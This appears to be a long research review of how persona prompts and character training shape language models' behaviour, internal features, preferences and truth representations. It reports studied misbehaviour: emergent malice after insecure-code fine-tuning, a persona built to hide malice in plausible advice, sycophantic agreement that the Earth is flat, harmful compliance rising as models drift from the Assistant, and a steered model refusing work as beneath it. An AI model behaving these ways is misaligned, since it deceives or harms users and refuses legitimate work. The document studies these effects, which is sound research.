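The case for an Assistant core is weaker because it relies heavily on only 15 Assistant features. Every message in the role-play setting was emotional, so any sympathetic speaker might activate a feature for validating emotions. The story requests had no upset user to comfort, which could explain why the feature was absent there. An early feature for being an artificial system is harder to explain away. It was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the persona, so even the dog persona seems to keep some trace of being an AI.

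### How Gemma and Llama differ

Danilov and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B with independently trained autoencoders. Llama's Assistant features were active in 74% of Assistant samples on average, 56% of persona samples and almost no stories. Its clearest immersion feature was active in at least 99.8% of samples for every persona and never for the default Assistant.

The models differed when they had no assigned persona. Gemma sometimes became immersed after a single emotional message, most often when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%). It then answered theatrically, sometimes with stage directions. In ten-turn conversations with an upset user, Gemma's immersion was high from the first reply and averaged 72% of its level with assigned personas. Llama's immersion started at zero but reached its assigned-persona level by the fourth turn. Neither model became immersed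 in neutral conversations.

The 12 emotional openings came from messages that had triggered immersion in Gemma, so the comparison exaggerates the contrast between Gemma and Llama. But this selection doesn't fully explain Llama's slower start, because its feature was also inactive in all 7,500 single replies it gave as the Assistant. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama repeated safety refusals instead of turning theatrical, so the internal state doesn't always determine what the user sees.

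### From one reply to the next

A persona seems to be active while the model writes its replies but not while it processes the user's messages. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) studied a conversation that gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to claim that it is conscious. They compared a normal run with one in which they held the model near the Assistant on the Assistant Axis while it wrote its replies. During the user's messages, the model's positions on the axis were almost identical in the two runs.

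The model could restore the persona through attention, which retrieves stored information about earlier tokens. To test this, Beckmann and Butlin shifted the stored activations for the model's own past replies towards the Assistant without changing the text. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and a language model with the altered ones.

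This suggests a second way one overdone reply could encourage another. Besides copying its earlier words, the model can retrieve the internal state that produced them. But the experiment used one conversation and one model, and the paper describes the results as preliminary.

The user's latest message can also shift the model's internal state. In conversations simulated by Lu and colleagues, the content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the Assistant Axis. Practical requests kept the model close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and requests for a particular voice moved it away. This may be why Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters faded faster when users wanted practical help. However, the simulated conversations had no assigned persona, so they don't show how far a practical request would move a model away from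 a persona it had been told to adopt.

### Can style be changed without changing content?

Each attention layer consists of several heads, which retrieve information separately. Izawa and colleagues looked for the heads that contribute most to persona vectors, using six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and being a "loser" (chronically helpless). In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three heads in a single layer were among the top contributors for all six traits. The researchers call them style modulation heads.

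To test prompting directly, the researchers gave Qwen prompts that induced the traits, then set the output of the most important attention heads in three layers to zero. The traits became much weaker, while coherence and scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, remained stable. Disabling random heads didn't weaken the traits. Prompted traits therefore depend on a small part of the model that contributes little to MMLU performance.

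Steering only these heads also worked better than the standard method of steering the model's whole internal state at a layer. In Qwen, Izawa and colleagues could reach an average humour score of 60.7 by steering the heads and 17.8 with the standard method, while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. Across six traits, each strengthened and weakened, steering the heads did best in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

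These results don't show that style and content are fully separable. An MMLU answer is a choice from a list, which leaves little room for style, so the test can't show whether Mara would keep the sea terms out of her repair instructions. The same heads are also involved in hallucination, which is a fault of content. When the researchers amplified harmful traits, steering the heads sometimes damaged knowledge or instruction following more than the standard method did. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, so they may be harder to isolate. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) also found that performance on its tasks differed by about 12% between high and low openness, and by about as much between high and low extraversion.

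Other evidence suggests that prompted characters leave much of a model's knowledge unchanged. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly while the models' internal representations of what is true remained largely intact. This fits the earlier finding that personas affect a model's manner more reliably than its decisions.

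### When trait directions form

Trait vectors appear long before a model is trained to be an Assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. A base model isn't trained to follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text.

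The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may have existed earlier, but the model couldn't yet write well enough for the researchers to extract them. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, so later training had not replaced the directions. But evil and sycophancy did become harder to induce, mainly during preference training, as did impoliteness, mainly during supervised fine-tuning.

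The first vectors changed substantially during the rest of pre-training. Their similarity to the vectors at the end was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Traits also developed at different speeds. Evil was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. In a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors were already usable at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pre-training, but most of its early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

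A direction can also represent a particular version of a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a judge classify the motives in the evil replies, and found that cruelty for pleasure became more common early in training, while harm in the name of an ideal stayed rare. Their prompts may explain some of this pattern. Even so, a model told to be blunt might also pick up other traits that tend to accompany bluntness in its training text, such as rudeness.

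### Is a trait active when it is irrelevant?

When Mara answers the spreadsheet question in plain language, her seafaring traits could be inactive, or active but suppressed before they affect her wording. The difference matters because suppressed traits might resurface in a longer or more emotional conversation. To tell these apart, a researcher could measure Mara's position along each trait's vector, both on questions that call for the trait and on questions that don't, then subtract the default Assistant's position on the same questions. None of these studies makes that comparison, but some provide partial evidence.

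In the experiments by Danilov and colleagues, two thirds of the messages to each persona were identical to those the Assistant received. These messages were about the feelings of the user or someone else, and had nothing to do with the personas. Poppy's features for dogs and childlike speech were still active often enough to pass the selection, which suggests that a persona's content can remain active on unrelated subjects. However, the study didn't compare these messages with ones about dogs, and emotional messages may prompt a character to show its personality in a way that a question about a spreadsheet would not.

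Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B their 275 role prompts combined with ten unrelated questions, and followed each answer with a harmful request. The model tended to comply more often when its first answer was further from the Assistant along the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The roles had evidently affected the model's internal state during the unrelated question. But the axis measures distance from the Assistant, not any particular trait. An angel and a demon were about equally far away, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

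Even a direct measurement would need checking against the replies. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight problem-solving styles, such as planner and verifier, while four models reasoned through exam questions. The paper ranked the styles by how active each style's direction was in a paragraph, then compared the ranking with another model's label for the text. In only two of the four models, this ranking identified the labeled style better than a fixed ranking by how common the styles were. A bluntness vector could likewise be active in an answer that readers wouldn't call blunt, either because the model is suppressing the trait or because the vector measures something else.

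## Prompting a character compared with training one in

A developer can describe a character in the system prompt or fine-tune the model until it plays the character without a description. AI companies use the second approach, called character training, to give their assistants traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, but they don't publish the full details. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) presents the first open version and reports that it produces more coherent characters than prompting does and avoids the "over-exaggerated responses" of similar studies.

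### How Open Character Training works

The method starts with a constitution, a list of about ten traits written in the first person. One line for a humorous character reads, "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter." Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including sarcastic, remorseful, mathematical and loving ones, and a misaligned one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They trained each persona into three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

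The first round of training is distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air. The teacher answers a set of requests in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answers the same requests without the constitution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the student on each pair of answers, treating the teacher's as the better one.

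In the next round, introspection, the student produces its own training data. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The constitution is in the prompt while the student writes, but Maiya and colleagues remove it before fine-tuning the student on the results. In one biography, a Llama model with a nonchalant persona explained its name as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". This detail is not in the constitution, and the researchers suspect that training on such invented details gives the student a fuller character.

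Several of these choices could encourage exaggeration. The teacher's prompt describes an AI that wants to achieve "their goals of expressing their core character traits", and the researchers started the teacher's reasoning with a sentence about matching its response to those traits. They also treated the teacher's answer as the better one in every comparison, even when the request had nothing to do with the traits.

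Maiya and colleagues set β, the parameter that determines how far ideal DPO training overshoots a persona, to only 0.1. At that value, ideal training would put a catchphrase found in 60% of the teacher's answers and 10% of the student's into practically every answer. Real training stops well short of that. They also added a penalty for moving away from the original model and a term that rewards imitating the teacher's answers, both of which should limit the overshoot. They didn't measure how much remained.

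### Staying in character under pressure

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the characters were more than role-play by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 requests. A classifier trained on the models' ordinary replies then predicted which of the 11 personas each new reply came from. Models with a persona prompt often reverted to the generic Assistant. Activation steering preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and character training preserved it best on average.

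Another test measured whether the character returned after an out-of-character reply. The original model answered a request as the default Assistant, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more." The results are F1 scores (maximum 1), which combine how many of a persona's replies the classifier finds with how often its guesses are right. After distillation alone, Llama scored 0.79, Qwen 0.66 and Gemma 0.84. With introspection added, they scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. Maiya and colleagues didn't run this test on prompted models.

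Both tests give a model a higher score when its persona persists, even though persistence is sometimes a fault. One of the eight instructions asks for a reply that feels true to "your real identity", and a model that is sarcastic by default can reasonably respond with sarcasm. But another reads, "Try VERY HARD to respond NEUTRALLY, without adopting any particular style." A sarcastic reply to that instruction clearly overexpresses the persona, yet it raises the model's score.

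### Coherence and exaggeration

Maiya and colleagues also had an LLM judge choose the more coherent reply in each pair, given the desired traits. The table shows how often the judge preferred the fully trained model.

| Fully trained model compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
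| Distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Two sarcastic replies from Llama illustrate the advantage of training over steering. When a user says that vaccines seem to be mostly a way for doctors to make money, the steered model calls them "A SCIENTIFIC MASTERPIECE OF GENIUS", then produces a long hyphenated string that makes little sense. The trained model begins, "Another brilliant observation from the depths of internet research, no doubt." Its reply is readable and responds to the claim, but nearly every sentence is sarcastic. The steered reply may be unusually bad because of the steering strength, which the researchers tuned by hand.

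The win rates over prompting are harder to interpret. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so it may have favored the trained replies because they resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as evaluators may introduce circularity, and they recommend human raters. The trained students had also learned from a stronger model's answers, while the prompted ones had to produce the character without that help. Some of the gap may therefore come from the teacher's ability and would shrink if a developer prompted a stronger model.

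The prompted models also received the teacher's system prompt, which emphasized expressing core traits. Nobody tested a prompt with instructions to show restraint.

Gemma's result suggests that the model matters as much as the method. Its win rate of 56.5% has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Maiya and colleagues say that prompted Gemma seemed less exaggerated and more realistic than the other two prompted models, and they think this explains the closer result. Gemma was the smallest of the three, so greater size can't explain why it seemed less exaggerated.

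### Realistic villains and excessive apologies

An appendix to *Open Character Training* addresses exaggeration more directly by comparing two harmful answers to a user who has had enough of her husband. The first is from an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. It suggests hiring a hitman and adds, "Think of it as self-care." The second is from the Llama model with the misaligned character, which sympathizes with the user and nudges her towards leaving by asking which parts of her marriage feel most suffocating. Maiya and colleagues describe the first kind of answer as closer to a cartoon villain.

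The comparison is presented as an anecdote, and it provides little evidence about prompting because both models were fine-tuned. The Llama model may also have been subtler because its constitution described advice that is "superficially plausible or helpful" but misleads the user, whereas nobody had described a character to GPT-4o. A prompt with the same wording might have had a similar effect.

Other samples in the paper show traits becoming stronger with introspection. When a user asks the remorseful Llama which five historical figures it would invite to dinner, it apologizes twice after distillation, but after introspection it apologizes three times and offers to try again. When a user asks the nonchalant Llama about a neighbour's dog that won't stop barking, it still mentions noise ordinances and animal control after distillation. After introspection, it leaves both out and recommends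 not worrying about it. The nonchalant persona is supposed to keep advice simple, but here it omits useful information. These are single samples, so they show only that introspection can intensify a trait.

### Replications and larger models

*Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a one-person replication on Llama 3.1 8B with a modified procedure, scores performed behaviour directly, which is rare. Across 47 training runs with five characters, alignment with the character rose from 0.57 to 0.79, while authenticity fell by 0.06, which the post describes as slightly more "performed" behaviour. The drop is small, but it goes against the claim that training makes characters less theatrical.

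The blogger mo, in a post also titled *Open Character Training*, trained a sycophantic character into Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller model agreed with users that the Earth is flat, while the larger one lavishly praised their curiosity but still told them the Earth is round. Mo also had the models choose between pairs of traits and ranked the traits by how often each was chosen. The rankings from before and after training correlated at 0.42 for the smaller model and 0.70 for the larger. The character seems to have affected the larger model's manner more than its substance, which is welcome when the character is a sycophant but might disappoint a developer who wanted to change a large model's judgement.

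mo also tried reinforcement learning in place of DPO, using a reward model trained on the teacher's and student's answers. The 8-billion-parameter model settled on a narrow set of phrases and often opened its replies with "A bold". With a stronger penalty for departing from the original model and no initial fine-tuning, these tics disappeared, but so did the sycophancy. mo concluded that the reward model had learned to recognize a style and not a character. As with OpenAI's goblins, training had rewarded a visible marker of the persona.

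In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared training with prompting more fairly, because each student's teacher was a copy of the same model with the constitution in its prompt. They trained Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to be moderately averse to risk. Such an agent should take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

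Prompting worked about equally well in all four models. After training, the Gemma students nearly matched their prompted teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. But when the researchers presented the choices in unfamiliar ways, such as within a larger piece of work, the best Qwen students chose correctly more often than their teachers.

The study also found overexpression in decisions, which most research on role-play doesn't measure. On gambles close to the point where a moderately cautious agent should switch its choice, the trained Gemma-4-31B was too cautious every time. Yet every constitution specified the exact degree of risk aversion, and the published example includes the line "I am risk-averse, not timid". Training also increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards, which none of the constitutions included.

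### Where trained characters appear

An operator can't remove a trained character by deleting an instruction, so its scope matters even more than a prompted character's. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Qwen model told to "act paranoid" gave a superficial performance and interrupted it with disclaimers about being an AI. Fine-tuning on paranoid behaviour had a broader effect, as the model then interpreted ambiguous situations in a paranoid way by default and no longer added disclaimers.

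Ordinary training settings may not be able to contain this spread. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models to give sycophantic or unsafe answers on one topic, then measured how often they did so on others. If *p* is the share of answers with the trait, their results fit

Φ⁻¹(*p* on another topic) ≈ *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(*p* on the training topic)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and *a* and *b* depend on the pair of topics. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the regularization mostly moved a model along the same line, so it reduced the spread mainly by weakening the trait itself. For sycophancy, the two shares were nearly equal. A model that flattered users in 80% of its answers on legal questions would do so in about 80% of its answers on sports. None of this training included examples of where to leave the trait out, which is what C3PO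 adds.

In one test, personas instilled by Open Character Training were harder to identify in an agentic task than in chat. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a replication using the released models, confirmed that a classifier could identify the personas from chat responses, with F1 between 0.86 and 0.94. The researchers then had the models use simulated tools to complete a task that ended with an email. When the same classifier was applied to the email, F1 fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, compared with about 0.09 for guessing.

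The replication treats this as a failure to generalize, but some of it could be appropriate restraint. A user's email to a colleague usually shouldn't be sarcastic just because the assistant is, and OpenAI has a similar rule for ChatGPT's selectable personalities. The classifier may also miss traits in emails because it was trained on chat replies. F1 in the emails was only 0.18 to 0.26 after distillation alone, so introspection made the characters show up more in the emails as well as making them more durable in chat.

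*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous draft, compares released Qwen models trained on constitutions with the original Qwen given the same constitutions as prompts. A group of models judged one another's answers to moral dilemmas, and these judgements were used to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. Training raised a model's rating on its own constitution by 156 points on average. Prompting worked very well for humour, sarcasm, nonchalance and poetry but much less well for some other traits. On the mathematical constitution, the trained model gained 223 points and the prompted one lost 26.

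Moral dilemmas seldom call for mathematics, however. We can't tell from the ratings whether the trained model's gain came from more precise reasoning, which would be integration, or from mathematical analogies where they didn't belong, which would be overexpression.

Training and prompting also had different side effects. The model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on the misaligned constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained on that constitution. Prompted sarcasm had no such effect. The judges found it "overtly performative", full of irony and mock enthusiasm, and didn't mistake it for hidden malice. The prompted version was therefore more theatrical but less worrying, so a developer who trains away the theatrics could end up with a more harmful character.

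Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that fine-tuned research models, including the Open Character Training ones, followed instructions less well than the original models and had less coherent preferences. One reader replied that "fried" was too strong and that the models' quirks were just more salient than they should be. Both descriptions fit overexpression, because a model whose character keeps it from following a format instruction is expressing that character beyond its scope.

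A prompt can still tone down a trained character. *Side Effects of Character Training* combined three trained characters with three prompts and calculated how much each contributed to the ratings. Overall, training accounted for 78.5% of the variance and the prompt for 21.5%. The prompt accounted for 4.8% on the loving constitution, 28.8% on the sarcastic one and 57.4% on the misaligned one. A loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's malice and sarcasm. The original Qwen had already been trained to be helpful and harmless, which may explain why prompts could restore kindness more easily than remove it.

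These studies show that training makes a character harder to dislodge and sometimes more natural, but they don't settle whether it reduces exaggeration. None measures how often a prompted and a trained version of the same character show a trait where it is irrelevant, and none covers the largest models. *A list of research directions in character training* mentions that Maiya and colleagues may be scaling up their experiments, and a commenter there doubts that results from a 7-billion-parameter model would carry over.

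### What developers advise for prompts

Most people who want a character can't train a model, so they rely on the prompt. Some AI agents keep the character in a text file called SOUL.md, which the software adds to the prompt in each session. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends a short file about tone, opinions, humour and bluntness, without a life story. It suggests being funny "when it fits" and swearing only where it works, and reminds users to check that the tone suits shared channels and customers.

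Nous Research's *Use SOUL.md with Hermes*, a guide for a similar agent, recommends putting instructions that should apply everywhere in SOUL.md and project-specific rules in another file. To change the agent's manner temporarily, for example to that of a patient teacher, users can switch personality with a command instead of editing the file. Nous Research warns against contradictions, generic filler and attempts to control the form of every reply. It recommends writing four to eight lines, talking to the agent for a while and then correcting whatever still seems wrong.

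Both guides are based on experience and opinion, not test results. The recommendation with the best experimental support is to limit when a trait applies, as the selective prompt in *BenchPreS* did for stored preferences. That prompt was barely more specific than "when it fits", so a general reminder may be enough for some models. Telling the model not to overact, as the Deflanderization prompt did, has weaker support.

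The evidence on length partly contradicts OpenClaw's rule that "Short beats long". Shorter prompts produced more extreme internal positions in Karny and colleagues' experiment, and guive's short description produced a stereotype. But guive wanted to portray a particular person, which takes more information than adjusting an assistant's manner, which is usually all a SOUL.md file does.

The wording of a description also affects training. Dhoot and colleagues found that statements such as "I am risk-averse" instilled the trait more strongly than rules beginning with "Whenever" in all four models. Adding worked examples usually didn't help and often weakened the result. They measured how strongly training instilled the trait, so their findings don't count against using conditions in a prompt meant to restrain one. A developer whose character overacts may even want the weaker wording.

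A revised prompt for Mara could apply some of this advice:

> You are Mara, a retired ship's captain. When a plan or a figure is wrong, you say so before anything else. You talk about ships if the user brings them up. You write instructions, code and anything the user will send to other people in plain language. You say "steady as she goes" only to someone who is panicking.

The second sentence replaces the adjective "blunt" with an action, because personas seem to affect behaviour more when their wording matches the model's task. The third and fourth limit the sea talk. The condition on the catchphrase is more speculative, since linking traits to situations had mixed results in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*. To test the prompt, a developer could remove one sentence at a time and compare Mara's answers about spreadsheets, shipping costs and storms at sea.

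## Competing accounts of what an assigned identity is to the model

An instruction about when Mara may talk about ships can stop a model from overdoing her persona, but it doesn't explain why the model overdid it. The explanation depends on what "You are Mara" changes. The model might be performing a character, predicting what a certain kind of person would write, adding stylistic touches to the default Assistant's answers, or acting on different preferences. How deep we should expect the exaggeration to go depends on which of these is happening.

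### Role-play

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Nature* in 2023 that a chatbot's behaviour should be understood as role-play. In Beckmann and Butlin's summary, a pre-trained model is an engine that can generate a vast range of characters to suit the context, such as a knowledgeable doctor or a paranoid conspiracy theorist, but isn't itself one of them. These characters don't last long.

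On one account, a model plays an assigned identity the way an actor plays a character. An actor who plays a flat-earther still knows that the Earth is round. If models work this way, exaggeration is a form of bad acting and should affect the model's speech and manner but not what it knows. It should be greatest when the identity is described in little detail, because the model has to invent the rest. An identity that changed what the model treats as true would count against this account.

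Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such changes with a truth probe, a classifier that uses a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. Their models played 15 characters, including Charles Darwin and generic figures from past eras. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. One statement of the first kind was that the luminiferous aether transmits light. If a persona affects only the model's words, the probe should score both sets as equally false.

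Given only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character. For all 15 characters, the statements the character would have believed scored closer to true than the other statements, but the difference was too small for them to score as true.

Sturgeon and colleagues also wrote a false claim into the model's reply, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table shows results for three kinds of training, with the shift measured on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Emergent misalignment is broad malice that develops after training on a narrow fault, such as bad medical advice.

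| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards true | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable, because it uses other false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model often withdrew the claim but kept speaking as the character, as an actor might. Open Character Training produced far more commitment and made the model deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The role-play account therefore fits prompted and lightly trained characters well, but the results of the deeper character training are evidence against it. The probe evidence is less certain than the behavioural evidence, because the probe may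 respond to how plausible a statement sounds.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model starts from the same idea but gives one character, the Assistant, a special status. According to Marks and colleagues, pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Later training examples act as evidence. When the model learns to give reply *y* to message *x*, hypotheses under which the Assistant would say *y* gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. So can a system prompt, which *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes as guiding which persona the model expresses.

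An invented calculation shows how this could produce overexpression. Suppose that one in ten sea captains in the training text is a stock character who never stops talking about the sea. Suppose also that a description with a catchphrase is 20 times as likely to introduce a stock captain as a realistic one. After the model processes Mara's description, the odds that she is a stock captain are

(1/9) × 20 = 20/9

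or a probability of 69%. If a stock captain is five times as likely as a realistic one to fill a reply with sea terms, one such reply raises the odds to 100/9, or 92%. The exaggeration is then a reasonable inference from the prompt, and each overdone reply makes the next one more likely. The remedy would be text that rarely accompanies stock captains, such as a scene in which Mara quietly does her accounts. This fits guive's experience that a full story produced a better character than a short description did.

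The best evidence for the persona selection model comes from training. A model that learned to use archaic bird names also began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who uses those names probably lives in that century. They also discuss inoculation prompting, in which developers add an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. A model trained on insecure code doesn't become broadly malicious if the prompts include a request for insecure code, because the request explains the code without implying a malicious character.

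By the same reasoning, replies rewarded under ChatGPT's Nerdy prompt should have had little effect on the default Assistant, yet mentions of goblins spread to it. This isn't a clear counterexample, because the prompt apparently asked for playfulness, not goblins, so the model could still have inferred that the Assistant likes goblins.

That flexibility is a weakness. In the comments on the post by Marks and colleagues, one reader objected that most of the evidence would have seemed to support the account even if the results had been the opposite. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the account would also have fitted a language model that stayed harmless after training on such code. A co-author replied that the training examples look deliberately harmful and that the opposite result would have been hard to explain in the case of the bird names. The reader conceded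 the point about the bird names but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

If a description selects one person from many who fit it, separate conversations should produce different people. In Suchecki and Florès's repeated runs, however, the same persona mostly gave the same answers, which counts against this prediction. The prompt seems to have selected a type rather than an individual. Defenders can reply that later training narrowed the distribution or that the simulation is imperfect, a possibility Marks and colleagues explicitly allow. Both replies are plausible, but they make the account harder to test.

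### An Assistant underneath

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas, which are stable profiles with broadly coherent values, from roles, which are shallower and sit on top of personas. The Assistant is a persona in this sense, while Darwin, when a model is prompted to play him, is only a role. They cite work by Berczi and Kim in which an Assistant playing Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, refuses harmful requests, but a model in which researchers have induced Voldemort more deeply does not.

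On this layered account, overexpression is decoration, like the sea terms in Mara's "Ahoy, sailor!" reply. The Assistant may add so many of them because it is eager to follow instructions. The account predicts that a persona will be strongest in wording and weakest in choices the Assistant would make differently, and that the Assistant will return as the persona fades. Much of the evidence on choices and long conversations fits these predictions, as does the finding that some of the Assistant's internal features stay active under a persona.

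An experiment by Marks and colleagues provides a different kind of support, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that the model was writing as somebody else. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides between two tasks, a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water, and the model continued the message in the user's voice. When heads meant the dice problem, it wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model usually gave both results about equal probability.

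The layered account holds that the Assistant lies beneath every assigned identity. If so, the Assistant's preferences should still be detectable when the model plays another character. One study looked for them, and failing to find them would count against the account.

### Preferences that change with the persona

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had models choose repeatedly between two tasks and used the choices to calculate how much each model valued each task. They then trained a probe to predict these values from the model's activations *x*:

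predicted value = *w* · *x* + *b*

The direction *w* is the preference vector, which the researchers trained on the default Assistant without any persona prompt. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

They then gave Gemma an evil persona, Damien Kross, and measured 500 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply fulfilled a harmful request and the other a benign request on the same topic. Harmful replies scored 4.52 points lower than benign ones under the Assistant persona but 1.15 points higher under the evil one. The gap didn't reverse on a comparison probe that used only an embedding of the conversation's text, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the change. In Qwen, the gap shrank but didn't reverse.

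Beckmann and Butlin, who co-wrote that study, suggest more broadly that a model's judgement itself may depend on the persona, not just how the model expresses it. If so, an exaggerated trait reflects a change in the model's preferences, which can affect which topics it raises and which options it picks as well as how it speaks.

Smaller experiments by Gilg and colleagues bring this close to everyday overexpression, because they show that one line about a hobby can change how a model rates tasks that merely touch on the subject. Telling a model "You adore cheese" raised the preference scores of tasks that involved cheese and made the model choose them more often, even when cheese was incidental, as in a maths problem about cheese. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from dislike to enthusiasm for talks about AI. The task matching that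 interest gained the most out of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma.

Adding the preference vector to Gemma's activations during open-ended conversation could also exaggerate the active persona. It appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. Under the default Assistant, the same steering didn't measurably increase evil behaviour, but it made the model assert its preferences and turn down some work as beneath it. These conversations are only illustrations, but they suggest that one shared signal can strengthen very different personas.

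The study also provides evidence against an underlying Assistant. Gilg and colleagues trained separate probes on six assigned personas and applied each probe to the other five. If every persona contained a remnant of the Assistant, the predictions should have leaned towards the Assistant's preferences. Instead, they correlated more strongly with the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on (0.67 on average) than with the Assistant's (0.38). After the researchers controlled for the two personas involved, the mathematician's preferences matched the predictions best. The Assistant's came second, barely distinguishable from those of two other personas. This counts against a layered account of preferences in Gemma, but the Assistant could still persist in a persona's manner or knowledge.

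The persona prompts limit how far these results extend to a character like Mara, because they describe at length which tasks each character likes. Damien Kross's prompt includes "Constructive tasks disgust you", and the mathematician's describes creative writing as feeling like a waste of time. Mara's description includes no such preferences, so it might change the model's ratings much less.

The preference vector doesn't transfer to every persona. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe didn't predict the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10), and the sadist's probe didn't predict the Assistant's (0.05). This suggests that personas don't always use the same internal representation for preferences. The result is still consistent with the idea that preferences depend on the persona, since the sadist clearly had different preferences.

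### Claims that change from false to true

Some surprising evidence for the persona-relative account concerns how models represent truth. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and recorded its activations as it processed each possible answer. Using general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, they found a direction in the activations that separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

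Such a direction might represent only the answer the conversation calls for. To check, the researchers told the model it was opposite day and that it should answer everything wrongly. Correct and incorrect answers swapped sides along the direction, so they fitted a new one that also had to classify opposite-day answers by their actual truth.

Even this sturdier direction reversed in longer conversations. In one, Gemma appears to explain the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Another model wrote this conversation, and the researchers inserted it into Gemma's context. Afterwards, Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, and its wrong answers now fell on the true side of the internal direction. Its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%, and those answers mostly kept their positions.

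In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the truth direction, an internal marker of what the model treats as true, reversed each time the speaker changed. Beckmann and Butlin count this as persona-relative truth, but Lampinen and colleagues interpret it as role-play. A lasting change of belief wouldn't reverse with every turn. Science fiction stories had much weaker effects, so unusual content alone wasn't enough, and the model apparently had to be the one making the claims. But if this is role-play, it involves more than the actor analogy suggests, because it also changes the model's internal marker of truth.

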